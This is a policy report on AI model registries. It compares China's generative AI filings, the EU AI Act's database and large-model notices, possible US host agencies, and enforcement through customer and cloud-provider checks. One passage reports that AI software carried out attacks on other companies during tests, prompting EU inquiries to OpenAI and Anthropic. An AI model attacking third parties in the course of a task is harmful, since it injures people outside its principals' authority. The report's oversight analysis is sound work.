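The latest official figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. By 31 October, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and 955 applications had completed the lighter local registration. In September and October, 133 services and 224 applications were added to the two lists. Three of the new services run directly on mobile phones, and one simulates human companionship.

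| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), which also reports that 446 of the 748 services completed their filing in 2025. Another 497 services completed theirs in the first ten months of 2026, about 50 a month. If all provinces took two months to review a filing, as Beijing says they do, officials would have about 100 services under review at any time.

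For anyone planning an American registry, these figures show how fast the work grows when the law covers services and not just the most powerful models. None of them is a count of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was thinking of reserving the full procedure for riskier models. BIS expected to hear from at most 15 companies, so American officials would have far less to do than the CAC even if they tested every model those companies released.

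An application already on the market must display, in a prominent place or on its product page, the name of the model it uses and that model's filing number, or the application's own number. This is the nearest working equivalent of Hadfield's plan to make customers ask for proof of registration. The Chinese rule puts the duty on the seller rather than the buyer, which seems easier to enforce because an official can check the display without knowing who the customers are.

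Officials also get help from large online platforms. The first phase of a national campaign in 2025 targeted unfiled models, among other abuses. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes how the local office in Shanghai had 15 big websites, including the video site Bilibili and the shopping site Pinduoduo, remove unfiled AI products and tools for cloning people's faces and voices without permission. By June 2025 the platforms had taken more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents offline. Nationwide, most penalties local authorities imposed concerned content or missing filings.

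The numbers have since grown. *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that officials dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign. It is unclear how many of these were non-compliant simply because they had not been filed. But the campaigns show that many developers evade a filing duty even in a state with unusual power over its internet companies. Most of the products were presumably small and built on someone else's model, and an American frontier registry would not try to list them.

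### The European database for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act contains two duties that are easy to confuse because officials keep a list under each. Articles 49 and 71 require high-risk AI systems to be registered in a database. Article 52 requires developers of very large models to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. A developer can have one of these duties, both or neither.

The EU database covers AI in sensitive settings such as hiring, education, credit and policing. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must register itself and the software before putting the software on the market. A public authority that uses a listed system must register too. The European Commission runs the database. Most of it is public, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section. Convergence Analysis, the research group behind the 2024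 registry design, examined the plan that year and thought the database would mostly serve as a contact directory, alongside the much heavier duties imposed on the same systems.

Officials would learn very little about frontier models from the EU database. If a company sells hiring software that runs on GPT-5, that company files the entry, and the entry describes the hiring software. OpenAI does not have to register GPT-5 in this database, and nobody has to report how much compute was used to train it. Montgomery's "precision regulation" would lead to a database much like this one, which is organised by use.

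#### What the Omnibus changed

The Act lets a company decide for itself that a system used in a listed field is not high-risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a person who then makes the decision. The company still has to register the system.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop that last requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, the EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust. The national governments and the European Parliament kept the requirement, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), but shortened the list of facts a company must supply. The Parliament says the list was shortened to lower costs.

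The dispute matters for American designs, which have no such rule. If a company decides that its system is exempt and files nothing, officials never learn of the decision. A short entry explaining why the company thinks the system is exempt gives them something to check. American officials could ask for the same entry from a developer whose model falls just under the threshold, or whose high-risk status depends on how one reads a test result. The entry would be about a page long.

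The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in the listed fields from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the relevant chapter. The duty to register is in section 5, so the delay does not formally cover it. But the duty probably has no practical effect before December 2027, because section 1 contains the test for what counts as high-risk, and until that test applies, a company can hardly have a high-risk system to register. There is therefore no evidence yet of what the database can achieve.

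### What became of the database for foundation models

The European draft that Hadfield and her co-authors referred to in July 2023 was the Parliament's negotiating text from June. It would have required developers to register every foundation model, whatever its size, in the public database. Each entry would have described the sources of the training data, the model's abilities and foreseeable risks, the computing power and training time, and the model's performance on standard tests.

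That list is close to what Hadfield wanted to collect, but small developers would have had to file as well.

Negotiators dropped the duty in talks with national governments, which ended in a political agreement that December, and divided its contents among several other duties. All developers of general-purpose models now have to keep technical documentation for the authorities and publish a summary of their training data. Only those with the largest models have to notify the Commission. Instead of a public register, the Commission has to publish a list of those models. The provision on the list, which appears under an earlier number in Algolia's *Article 52b*, already required the Commission to respect trade secrets when publishing it.

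The EU moved partway toward the American position by keeping details confidential and setting a threshold that exempts small models. It still requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which Hadfield's registry does not. Enforcers found this summary useful, for reasons that became clear in August 2026.

### Notifying the Commission about a large model

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has abilities strong enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The text currently in force is on the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

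Under the second half of that rule, the Commission learns of a model earlier than American officials would under the 2024 design. Suppose a company approves a training run on 1 March, knowing that the run will pass 10^25 operations. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, perhaps before the run has started. Under the 2024 design, it could wait until the day it gave the public access to the model.

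The notice requires little information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, it must include an estimate of the training compute and an explanation of how the developer arrived at it. The developer may also argue in the notice that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the stricter category.

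The Commission may also designate a model that nobody notified, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Compute is only one of the criteria it applies. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of small models that learn from large ones. A student model trained with 3.4 × 10^24 operations would fall below both the European and American thresholds, but the Commission could still designate it if it found the model. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

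Article 52 does not require the developer to wait for an answer before release. Under this report's definitions it is a notification, and the Commission's published list makes part of it a registry.

#### Where the details go

Developers send their notices through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page describes. They also use it to report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice use it to submit their safety frameworks and a report on each model. Those that have not signed are instead expected to explain how they intend to comply.

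Together, these documents can contain about as much information as the single filing McKernon and colleagues designed, though they arrive at different times. The platform also addresses SIIA's objection to the BIS plan, under which American companies would have emailed their secrets.

The list is meant to be published so that everyone else can see which models are in the stricter category. The Act requires the Commission to keep it up to date but sets no deadline for the first edition and does not say what an entry must contain. The Commission could meet the duty with a list of names, which would still be enough for a business to check a supplier. McKernon and colleagues would let the public see only what that check requires.

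The EU wrote its rules first, whereas Hadfield would collect facts before deciding on rules. A developer whose model falls in the stricter category must assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. The Commission learns from the notices which developers have these duties. This avoids the criticism by Guha and colleagues that filings may not inform any decision. But the EU had to decide what to require of developers while scientists still disagreed about the dangers.

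### The first months of European enforcement

For a year, developers had to notify the Commission, but it could not fine them. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A fine can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they put on the market before August 2025 comply.

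The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One group covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of these requests, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

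The second group is a small real-life test of Hadfield's claim that officials can use missing filings to decide where to look. It worked in that the office could identify the companies with missing summaries and question them, partly because the summaries are public and anyone can notice when one is missing. With as many as 30 companies in the group, it seems unlikely that they all had something to hide, and more likely that many had put the job off or thought the rule did not apply to them.

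By October the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks their software had carried out on other companies during tests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both companies had already admitted the attacks, so the requests don't show that notification gave the Commission early warning.

Campaigners want the office to move quickly. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that researchers and civil society groups sent the Commission a letter in July, urging it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years, and advised officials to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Officials also have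 to take the US government into account. President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law.

An American registrar would face that last difficulty with foreign developers, since Hadfield wants them to register before they sell in the United States, but not with American firms.

### The same model under each system

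A Chinese company that trained a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations would face different requirements if it wanted to sell the model as a chatbot in China, the EU and a United States that had adopted the 2024 design. In China, it would submit its blocked keywords and test questions, open accounts for officials, and wait for approval. In the EU, it would send the Commission a compute estimate and could launch without permission, provided it met the Act's other duties. In the United States, it would file nothing, because the model is below 10^26 operations, unless someone had demonstrated that the model makes a high-risk field easier to enter.

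If the company never offers the model to others and uses it only in its own laboratory, it may not have to file anywhere. The Chinese procedure covers services that reach the public. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It is not obvious how this exclusion fits with the duty to notify as soon as a developer knows its model will pass the threshold. A developer that plans a European launch has good reason to notify early, but one with no such plans could argue that it has nothing to notify. All three systems are therefore weakest during a company's own tests, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

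China's experience is a better guide to how officials behave than to how well a registry detects dangerous models. The lawyers and industry insiders Bit Wise consulted agreed that the tests prioritize content control. The rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and a model could pass even if it were able to help someone design a pathogen. A very powerful model sold only to businesses might get less scrutiny than a modest chatbot. So the 1,245 filings do not show whether registration has made China safer from the dangers McKernon and colleagues worry about. The European system is aimed at those dangers, but by late 2026 it had been enforced for only a few months.

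The table compares the two European duties with the Chinese filing for public-facing generative AI and with the design by McKernon and colleagues, which no legislature has tried.

| | China: generative AI filing | EU: high-risk database | EU: notice of large models | 2024 registry design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | An AI system for a listed sensitive use | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Any of four tests, chiefly 10^26 operations |
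| Timing | Before launch, in practice | Before sale or first use | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will | Before the public gets access |
| Content | Self-assessment, labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions, access for testers | Contact details, purpose, short description | Compute estimate and method, with other documents sent separately | Size, compute, data types, security measures, test results |
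| Publicity | List of accepted services | Mostly public | Notice confidential, list of models public | Public can check only whether a model is registered |
| Approval | Needed in practice | None for the entry itself | None | None |
| Penalty | Removal of unfiled services, among others | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Fine set as a share of turnover, and a ban on using unregistered models |

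## Which US agency should hold the registry

China's registry is run by an internet regulator that can take unfiled services offline, and the European Union's notices go to an office that can fine developers. No US agency has a similar general power over AI developers. One federal office has required AI companies to answer questions, another knows how to test their models, and several others are good at protecting secret information.

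Hadfield and colleagues suggested three departments that could run the registry at first, but did not choose between them. Commerce handles technology standards and export controls. Energy, by their account, monitors AI safety and advises on the safety of technology that the government buys. Homeland Security is responsible for critical infrastructure. McKernon and colleagues named no agency, asking only for a government body that would do nearly all the work itself. They wanted it to be national because a city or state would struggle to enforce the duty to register against customers as well as developers.

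A suitable agency would have the power to compel developers to file, staff who understand the filings, the ability to keep them secret, and the authority to make rules when the form needs changing. It would have no duty to promote the industry, because an agency that is supposed to help AI companies compete may be reluctant to embarrass them. The table roughly compares the candidates in late 2026. It includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which has a leading role under the executive order of June 2026.

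| Host | Power to compel filings | Technical staff | Handling of secrets | Power to make rules | Duty to promote industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS (Commerce) | Used once on large AI models, in 2024 | Mostly export specialists | Used to company secrets | Yes, on exports | Partly |
| CAISI (Commerce) | None | Strong but few | Tests unreleased models | None | Yes |
| Energy | None over AI developers in general | Strong, in its laboratories | Very strong | Not for AI models | Weak, but it uses and builds AI |
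| Homeland Security | None over AI developers in general | Weakened by cuts | Used to data on cyberattacks | Not for AI models | No |
| NSA | None over AI developers in general | Strong on hacking | Very strong | None | No |
| New agency | Whatever Congress grants | None at first | None at first | Whatever Congress grants | None, if Congress leaves it out |

### BIS can compel and CAISI can test

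Commerce does well on these tests only if one counts its two offices together. BIS sent the compulsory survey of 2024, and it writes and enforces the export rules. It can also act very fast, because those rules let it send a company, without public consultation, an "is informed" letter that requires a licence for a particular export. The Institute for Law & AI's paper *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an August 2022 letter that required Nvidia to get a licence to export certain chips to China and Russia.

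CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which mostly writes voluntary standards. It tests models with their developers' agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center has some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. But neither the government nor the companies have to act on its findings.

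The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June shows that the department may act with little input from its technical experts. CAISI had apparently tested the models days before they went offline, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence on the decision. A law that put the registry in BIS would therefore have to require BIS to work with CAISI. BIS could collect the filings and follow up on missing ones, while CAISI could write the technical questions and review the answers. Both offices already report to the Secretary of Commerce, so Congress would not have to transfer any staff.

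### How much CAISI could take on

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Estimates of its British counterpart's funding range from about six to eight times as much, and Transformer reports that the British body has more than three times the staff. The think tank IFP estimated that CAISI had about $15 million available, including part of a loan from another federal fund. IFP also estimated that even a limited version of the center, able to run basic tests and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year.

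NIST (2026) planned to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. A House bill to make CAISI permanent would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought the center needed closer to $100 million. None of these amounts includes money earmarked for a registry. If a registry needed twenty staff at $250,000 each, including overheads, it would cost $5 million a year, which is small for the federal government but half of CAISI's 2026 appropriation.

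Money would not entirely solve the staffing problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House that people who can test models easily earn more in the private sector, and he wanted to bring them into government for "tours of duty". Such tours make sense for a testing body but are riskier for a registry, because an official who had spent two years reading every developer's filings would then go back to work for one of those developers. The law would need to restrict what these officials could read or where they could work afterwards.

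#### Who gives CAISI its orders

CAISI had two changes of director in about three months. The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says officials acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned that summer, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

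In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the president's new order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter, pointing out that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

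By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told reporters that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics feared politics would influence the center's findings, while others hoped the center would gain prominence and perhaps funding.

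For a confidential registry, the informal reporting is more worrying than the pause in publication, because the filings would be secret anyway. Developers would want to know who could read them. If White House staff can get filings just by asking, a company that has quarrelled with the president has good reason to file as little as possible. Congress could name the officials with access and require a record of every request.

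CAISI also fails the last test on paper. The House Science Committee (2026) describes NIST's mission as "to promote U.S. innovation", and the Commerce Department called the center "pro-innovation" when it replaced the AI Safety Institute in 2025. A testing body can promote an industry honestly by making its products more trustworthy. But a registrar sooner or later has to accuse an important company of filing a false entry, which is harder to combine with promoting the industry.

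### Energy, Homeland Security and the NSA

The Energy Department could keep the registry's contents secret. It runs the national laboratories, owns some of the world's fastest computers and has guarded nuclear weapons information for decades. But it has no general power to require AI developers to file anything. The Institute for Law & AI's paper lists the Atomic Energy Act among the less promising laws for overseeing AI.

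Homeland Security has a plausible reason to want the filings, since power companies and hospitals may be the victims when someone uses a model to attack computers. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, is the obvious part of the department to hold them. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The White House also proposed cutting CISA's budget by a further $700 million. CISA would find it hard to take on a new and sensitive job in that condition.

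The June 2026 order gave CISA a leading role, alongside the Treasury and the NSA, in testing models' hacking abilities. Commerce, acting through NIST, is only one of the bodies they consult. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order did not make clear which organisations would do some of the technical work, such as developing the tests, or what resources they would have.

The NSA would probably be the best of the candidates at keeping attackers out. But ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on advanced AI, advises against putting an AI oversight body in the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, or in any other intelligence agency. Legal restrictions on how intelligence agencies deal with Americans would make it difficult for them to work with American companies. The NSA's expertise is also mainly in one danger, hacking, and it isn't the obvious agency to assess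 whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

### The four options in the 2024 framework

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of future frontier models. Their covering letter, from the Office of Senator Reed (2024), cited testimony that the government might lack the legal authority to respond to extreme risks from such models. They wanted much more than a registry. According to the text in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), developers would notify the overseer before training a model with more than 10^26 operations and would need a licence before releasing it. The senators left the choice of overseer to Congress but described four possibilities:

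- An interagency committee could draw on specialists across the government and keep their departments coordinated. Its model would be the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses.
- The Commerce Department could use NIST and BIS to do the work.
- The Energy Department has expertise in high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories and is used to handling classified information.
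- A new agency might be needed because the risks do not fit neatly into any existing agency's responsibilities.

The senators wanted whichever body Congress chose to combine AI scientists and engineers with experts on loan from agencies that deal with biological, chemical, nuclear and computer security. They later settled on Commerce and, with Senator Maggie Hassan, introduced a bill that would create a new office there, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office.

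A registry needs staff to answer calls, correct entries and notice when an update is late, and a committee would have to give that work to one of its members anyway. A committee suits the work of CFIUS, which considers one deal at a time and can recommend that the president block it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes an existing government committee for testing, led by CAISI, with experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Those experts could read the filings they needed without their departments jointly owning the registry.

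#### The case for a new agency

The history of nuclear power is a good argument for a new agency. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then abolished it and gave safety regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, largely because critics thought the two jobs conflicted. If the Commerce Department both promoted American AI and policed developers' filings, it would face much the same conflict.

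ControlAI proposes a commission like the Securities and Exchange Commission, outside the Commerce Department, with roughly equal numbers of members from both parties and a chairman chosen by the president. It accepts that Congress might reasonably leave the work in Commerce instead. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, recommends that Congress direct one or more agencies, not necessarily new ones, to penalise developers that fail to deal with serious risks, so that the consequences do not depend on "political whims".

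A bipartisan commission would not guarantee independence, however. President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025. A new agency would also begin with no staff, no secure computers and no experience, and might take years to match what Commerce can already do. That is a lot of effort to register perhaps fifteen companies, but the case for a new agency is much stronger if Congress also wants it to set safety standards or issue licences. Hadfield's idea of the registry as a "seed crystal" suggests a compromise, in which a small office starts inside Commerce and moves out if its work grows.

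### What a president could do without Congress

Hadfield and colleagues thought that export-control and similar laws might allow registration to begin. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* examines whether the government could track and license frontier AI under existing law, and its short answer is "no". A simple registry has better prospects because it needs only part of that power.

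#### The Defense Production Act

The reporting duty Biden imposed relied mainly on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department. Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists doubted that Biden could use the power this way. They argued that the Act is about producing things, not restricting them, and that AI was not a national emergency.

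The Institute's paper calls both arguments legally dubious. The argument about production is especially weak against a registry, since a company that has to describe its model can still sell it. The argument about emergencies does not account for the Act's actual purpose, "national defense", a term whose definition Congress has repeatedly widened.

A better objection is that Biden wanted reports indefinitely, whereas Commerce had mostly used section 705 for surveys that recorded the state of an industry at one moment. President George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that using the section in peacetime to collect such data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark shows how unusual a permanent reporting duty would be, though it does not bind a court. Nobody had sued by the time the Institute published its paper, and the duty ended with Biden's order,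 so whether section 705 allows permanent reporting remains an open question.

The Act is also temporary. Congress renewed it in 2019 for six years, to September 2025. A registry that relied on section 705 would last only as long as Congress kept renewing the Act.

#### Export controls and other laws

Export law can stop a company from supplying a model, as it did with Mythos and Fable. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the government told Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, including those inside the United States, and the company cut off all its customers to ensure it complied.

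The order's legal basis is doubtful. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, arguing that it exceeds the government's authority, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the order required a licence for the models themselves and may have been aimed at potential access to their outputs, although BIS has said that such access does not count as a release. Export law also generally exempts software that anyone can freely obtain, so it would be a poor basis for registering open-weight models. An order like this one also requires a licence, which supporters of a registry say they want to avoid.

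Other laws could fill some of the gaps. The FTC can demand confidential business information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, so it could already send the registry's form to every frontier developer. However, it has little experience with weapons or national security. Emergency economic powers might cover foreign developers that sell in the United States, which the 2024 survey did not. But those powers exempt "informational materials", and it is unclear whether a model's weights count.

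None of these laws would let an agency impose Hadfield's proposed ban on ordinary businesses using unregistered models. A president could probably impose the same ban on federal contractors, because courts usually accept contract conditions that are reasonably related to economical and efficient purchasing. A developer could avoid the condition by giving up government business.

In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues claimed only that existing law might support a first round of questions to American companies. That claim therefore holds up, though under a law they had not named. A permanent registry with a ban on unregistered models would require new legislation from Congress.

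### Security, standards or enforcement

Officials would run the registry the way their agency usually works. Those at the Department of Energy or the NSA would probably guard the filings well and ask detailed questions about weapons and stolen model weights, but share little with the rest of the government. Those at Homeland Security would focus mostly on protecting infrastructure. CAISI would be the best at getting comparable test results from developers, but the least able to deal with a developer that refused to report.

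The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would emphasize enforcement and is the agency most likely to get a complete set of filings. Because its ordinary work is licensing exports, it is also the most likely to treat registration as permission. BIS would be the best place to start if the law made filings take effect on receipt and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote the questions, since a registry with missing entries is of little use. The Department of Energy would be the better choice if legislators worried more about theft than about developers failing to file.

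## How developers could be made to register

Whichever agency runs the registry needs a way to make developers register. McKernon and colleagues doubt that officials could do this alone, citing the US Internal Revenue Service, whose enforcement is limited by its budget and number of auditors. Both the 2023 and the 2024 proposals therefore rely mainly on depriving unregistered models of customers.

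Hadfield and colleagues' proposed ban would apply to everyone, including private individuals. McKernon and colleagues focused on businesses, because prosecuting every member of the public who used a chatbot would waste officials' time. Makers of phones, search engines and other software would have to check that the models they use or resell are registered. These duties could start six to twelve months after the registry opened, to give businesses time to learn about them. Fines on developers would be a secondary means of enforcement.

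### How a bank would check a model

Suppose a bank wants software that drafts replies to customers' complaints. The vendor is a small company that rents its model from a large developer. The bank asks which model the software uses, and the vendor provides the model's registry identifier. A bank employee looks up the identifier on the public list, sees that the registration is current, and keeps a record of the search.

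The search covers only the day of purchase, and the vendor might switch models a month later, so the bank's lawyers add a warranty to the contract. The vendor promises that any model it uses is registered if the law requires it. If the promise proves false, the bank can claim compensation. The vendor will want the same promise from the developer. McKernon and colleagues expect large customers to demand such warranties, which are already common in business contracts.

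If the bank skips the check and the model turns out to be unregistered, the bank itself faces a fine. McKernon and colleagues suggest small fines for minor breaches, rising to a substantial share of turnover for serious breaches by large organisations.

The check is harder if the model isn't on the list. Customers have to check only models that meet the registry's entry tests, and a vendor may say that its model is too small to meet them. A customer such as a bank cannot verify this, because it cannot count the operations used to train the model. A sensible law would protect a bank that relied in good faith on the vendor's written warranty, and fine the vendor if the warranty was false. Without that protection, cautious banks would buy only listed models, and small developers might have to register exempt models just to sell them.

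### How well similar checks have worked

McKernon and colleagues borrow the idea of third-party checks from banking, pharmacy and employment law. Banking has the longest record. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how compliance was low from 1972 to 1985, when American regulators failed to enforce banks' reporting duties. Reporting rose sharply after officials fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

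Customers also became better at avoiding the rules. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Others used shell companies to hide their identities. From January 2024 companies had to tell the Treasury who really owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies.

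Banks' checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in 2022. The 2024 federal budget gave $229 million to the Treasury office that enforces the rules. Third-party checks save the government money largely by making businesses do the work. Checking AI models should be far cheaper, since a bank has millions of customers to identify but perhaps a dozen AI suppliers.

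A bank that checked the registry would learn that a model was registered, but not whether it was safe. Prescription checks have the same weakness. American pharmacies must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription before supplying a controlled drug. This helps stop forgeries, but licensed doctors wrote many of the prescriptions that fed the opioid epidemic.

E-Verify is a federal system that employers use to check whether new hires may work in the United States, though most private employers don't have to use it. In a 2009 evaluation for the government, the research company Westat estimated that E-Verify cleared about half of the unauthorised workers it checked, mostly because they used someone else's identity. An AI vendor could cheat similarly by giving a bank the identifier of a registered model while running a cheaper, unregistered one. A digital certificate would show that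 the identifier was genuine, but not which model was answering the bank's requests.

### Checks by cloud providers

A cloud provider could check its customer while the customer's model was still in training. Egan and Heim proposed that the United States require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to verify who their biggest customers are. The provider would identify the customer's directors and real owners, ask what the computing was for, and report high-risk customers to the government. Officials could order the provider to cut off a customer that broke the rules.

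Providers bill customers by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate how much compute a customer uses without looking at its data. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, or about 35 million and 56 million chip-hours in this case.

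A developer that divided the work equally among three providers would use about 23 million chip-hours at each and never trigger a warning. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to detect this, though competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Dividing the work is technically awkward because training works best on chips with fast connections between them.

The provider's estimate would still be a poor substitute for a filing, because it could include compute that wasn't used for a final training run. The customer might be running a finished model for its own users, and developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. Officials could, however, treat a large estimate as a reason to ask whether the customer had a model to register.

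Under the 2024 registry, cloud providers also could not ask for a model's identifier during training, because developers need to register a model only before the public gets access to it. The law would need to require an earlier notice. A developer with its own data centres has no cloud provider to check on it, so Egan and Heim suggest that in-house computing might eventually need similar monitoring.

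#### The 2024 draft rule

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. An American developer could train a model of any size without appearing in these reports.

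The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a privacy group, pointed out that Americans would still have had to prove that they were American. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* also argued that the Stored Communications Act forbids providers to give the government some of the required customer details without a subpoena or other legal process. ITIF, a technology think tank, doubted that the checks would stop capable attackers. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts and went undetected for a long time.

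The draft was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order, the basis for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks came from an order Trump had signed in January 2021. A March 2026 presidential notice in the Federal Register marked Biden's order as revoked but not Trump's, so officials could probably revive the identity checks more easily than the AI reports.

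#### The export rule of November 2026

In January 2026 BIS used export law to make some chip sales to China conditional on the recipient running "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register. American officials would find it hard to inspect those checks.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that it is meant to stop companies from China and other restricted countries from renting advanced chips they cannot legally buy. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 useful operations in 90 days.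 The rule therefore applies even to customers with far too little capacity to train a model using 10^26 operations in that time.

Under US export rules for advanced AI chips, a supplier must ask whether a data centre serves any restricted companies. If the data centre won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A registry law could use the same presumption. A bank whose vendor refused to name its model would then have to assume that the model was unregistered.

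Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that companies may have to find out who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. BIS may also lack the legal power to make the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power, and had supported a bill to expand its authority.

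The rule would do little to enforce a general duty to register, since suppliers are looking for restricted companies, not unregistered models. But many suppliers now have to collect information about who uses their chips, so a later law could require them to ask about registration too at little extra cost.

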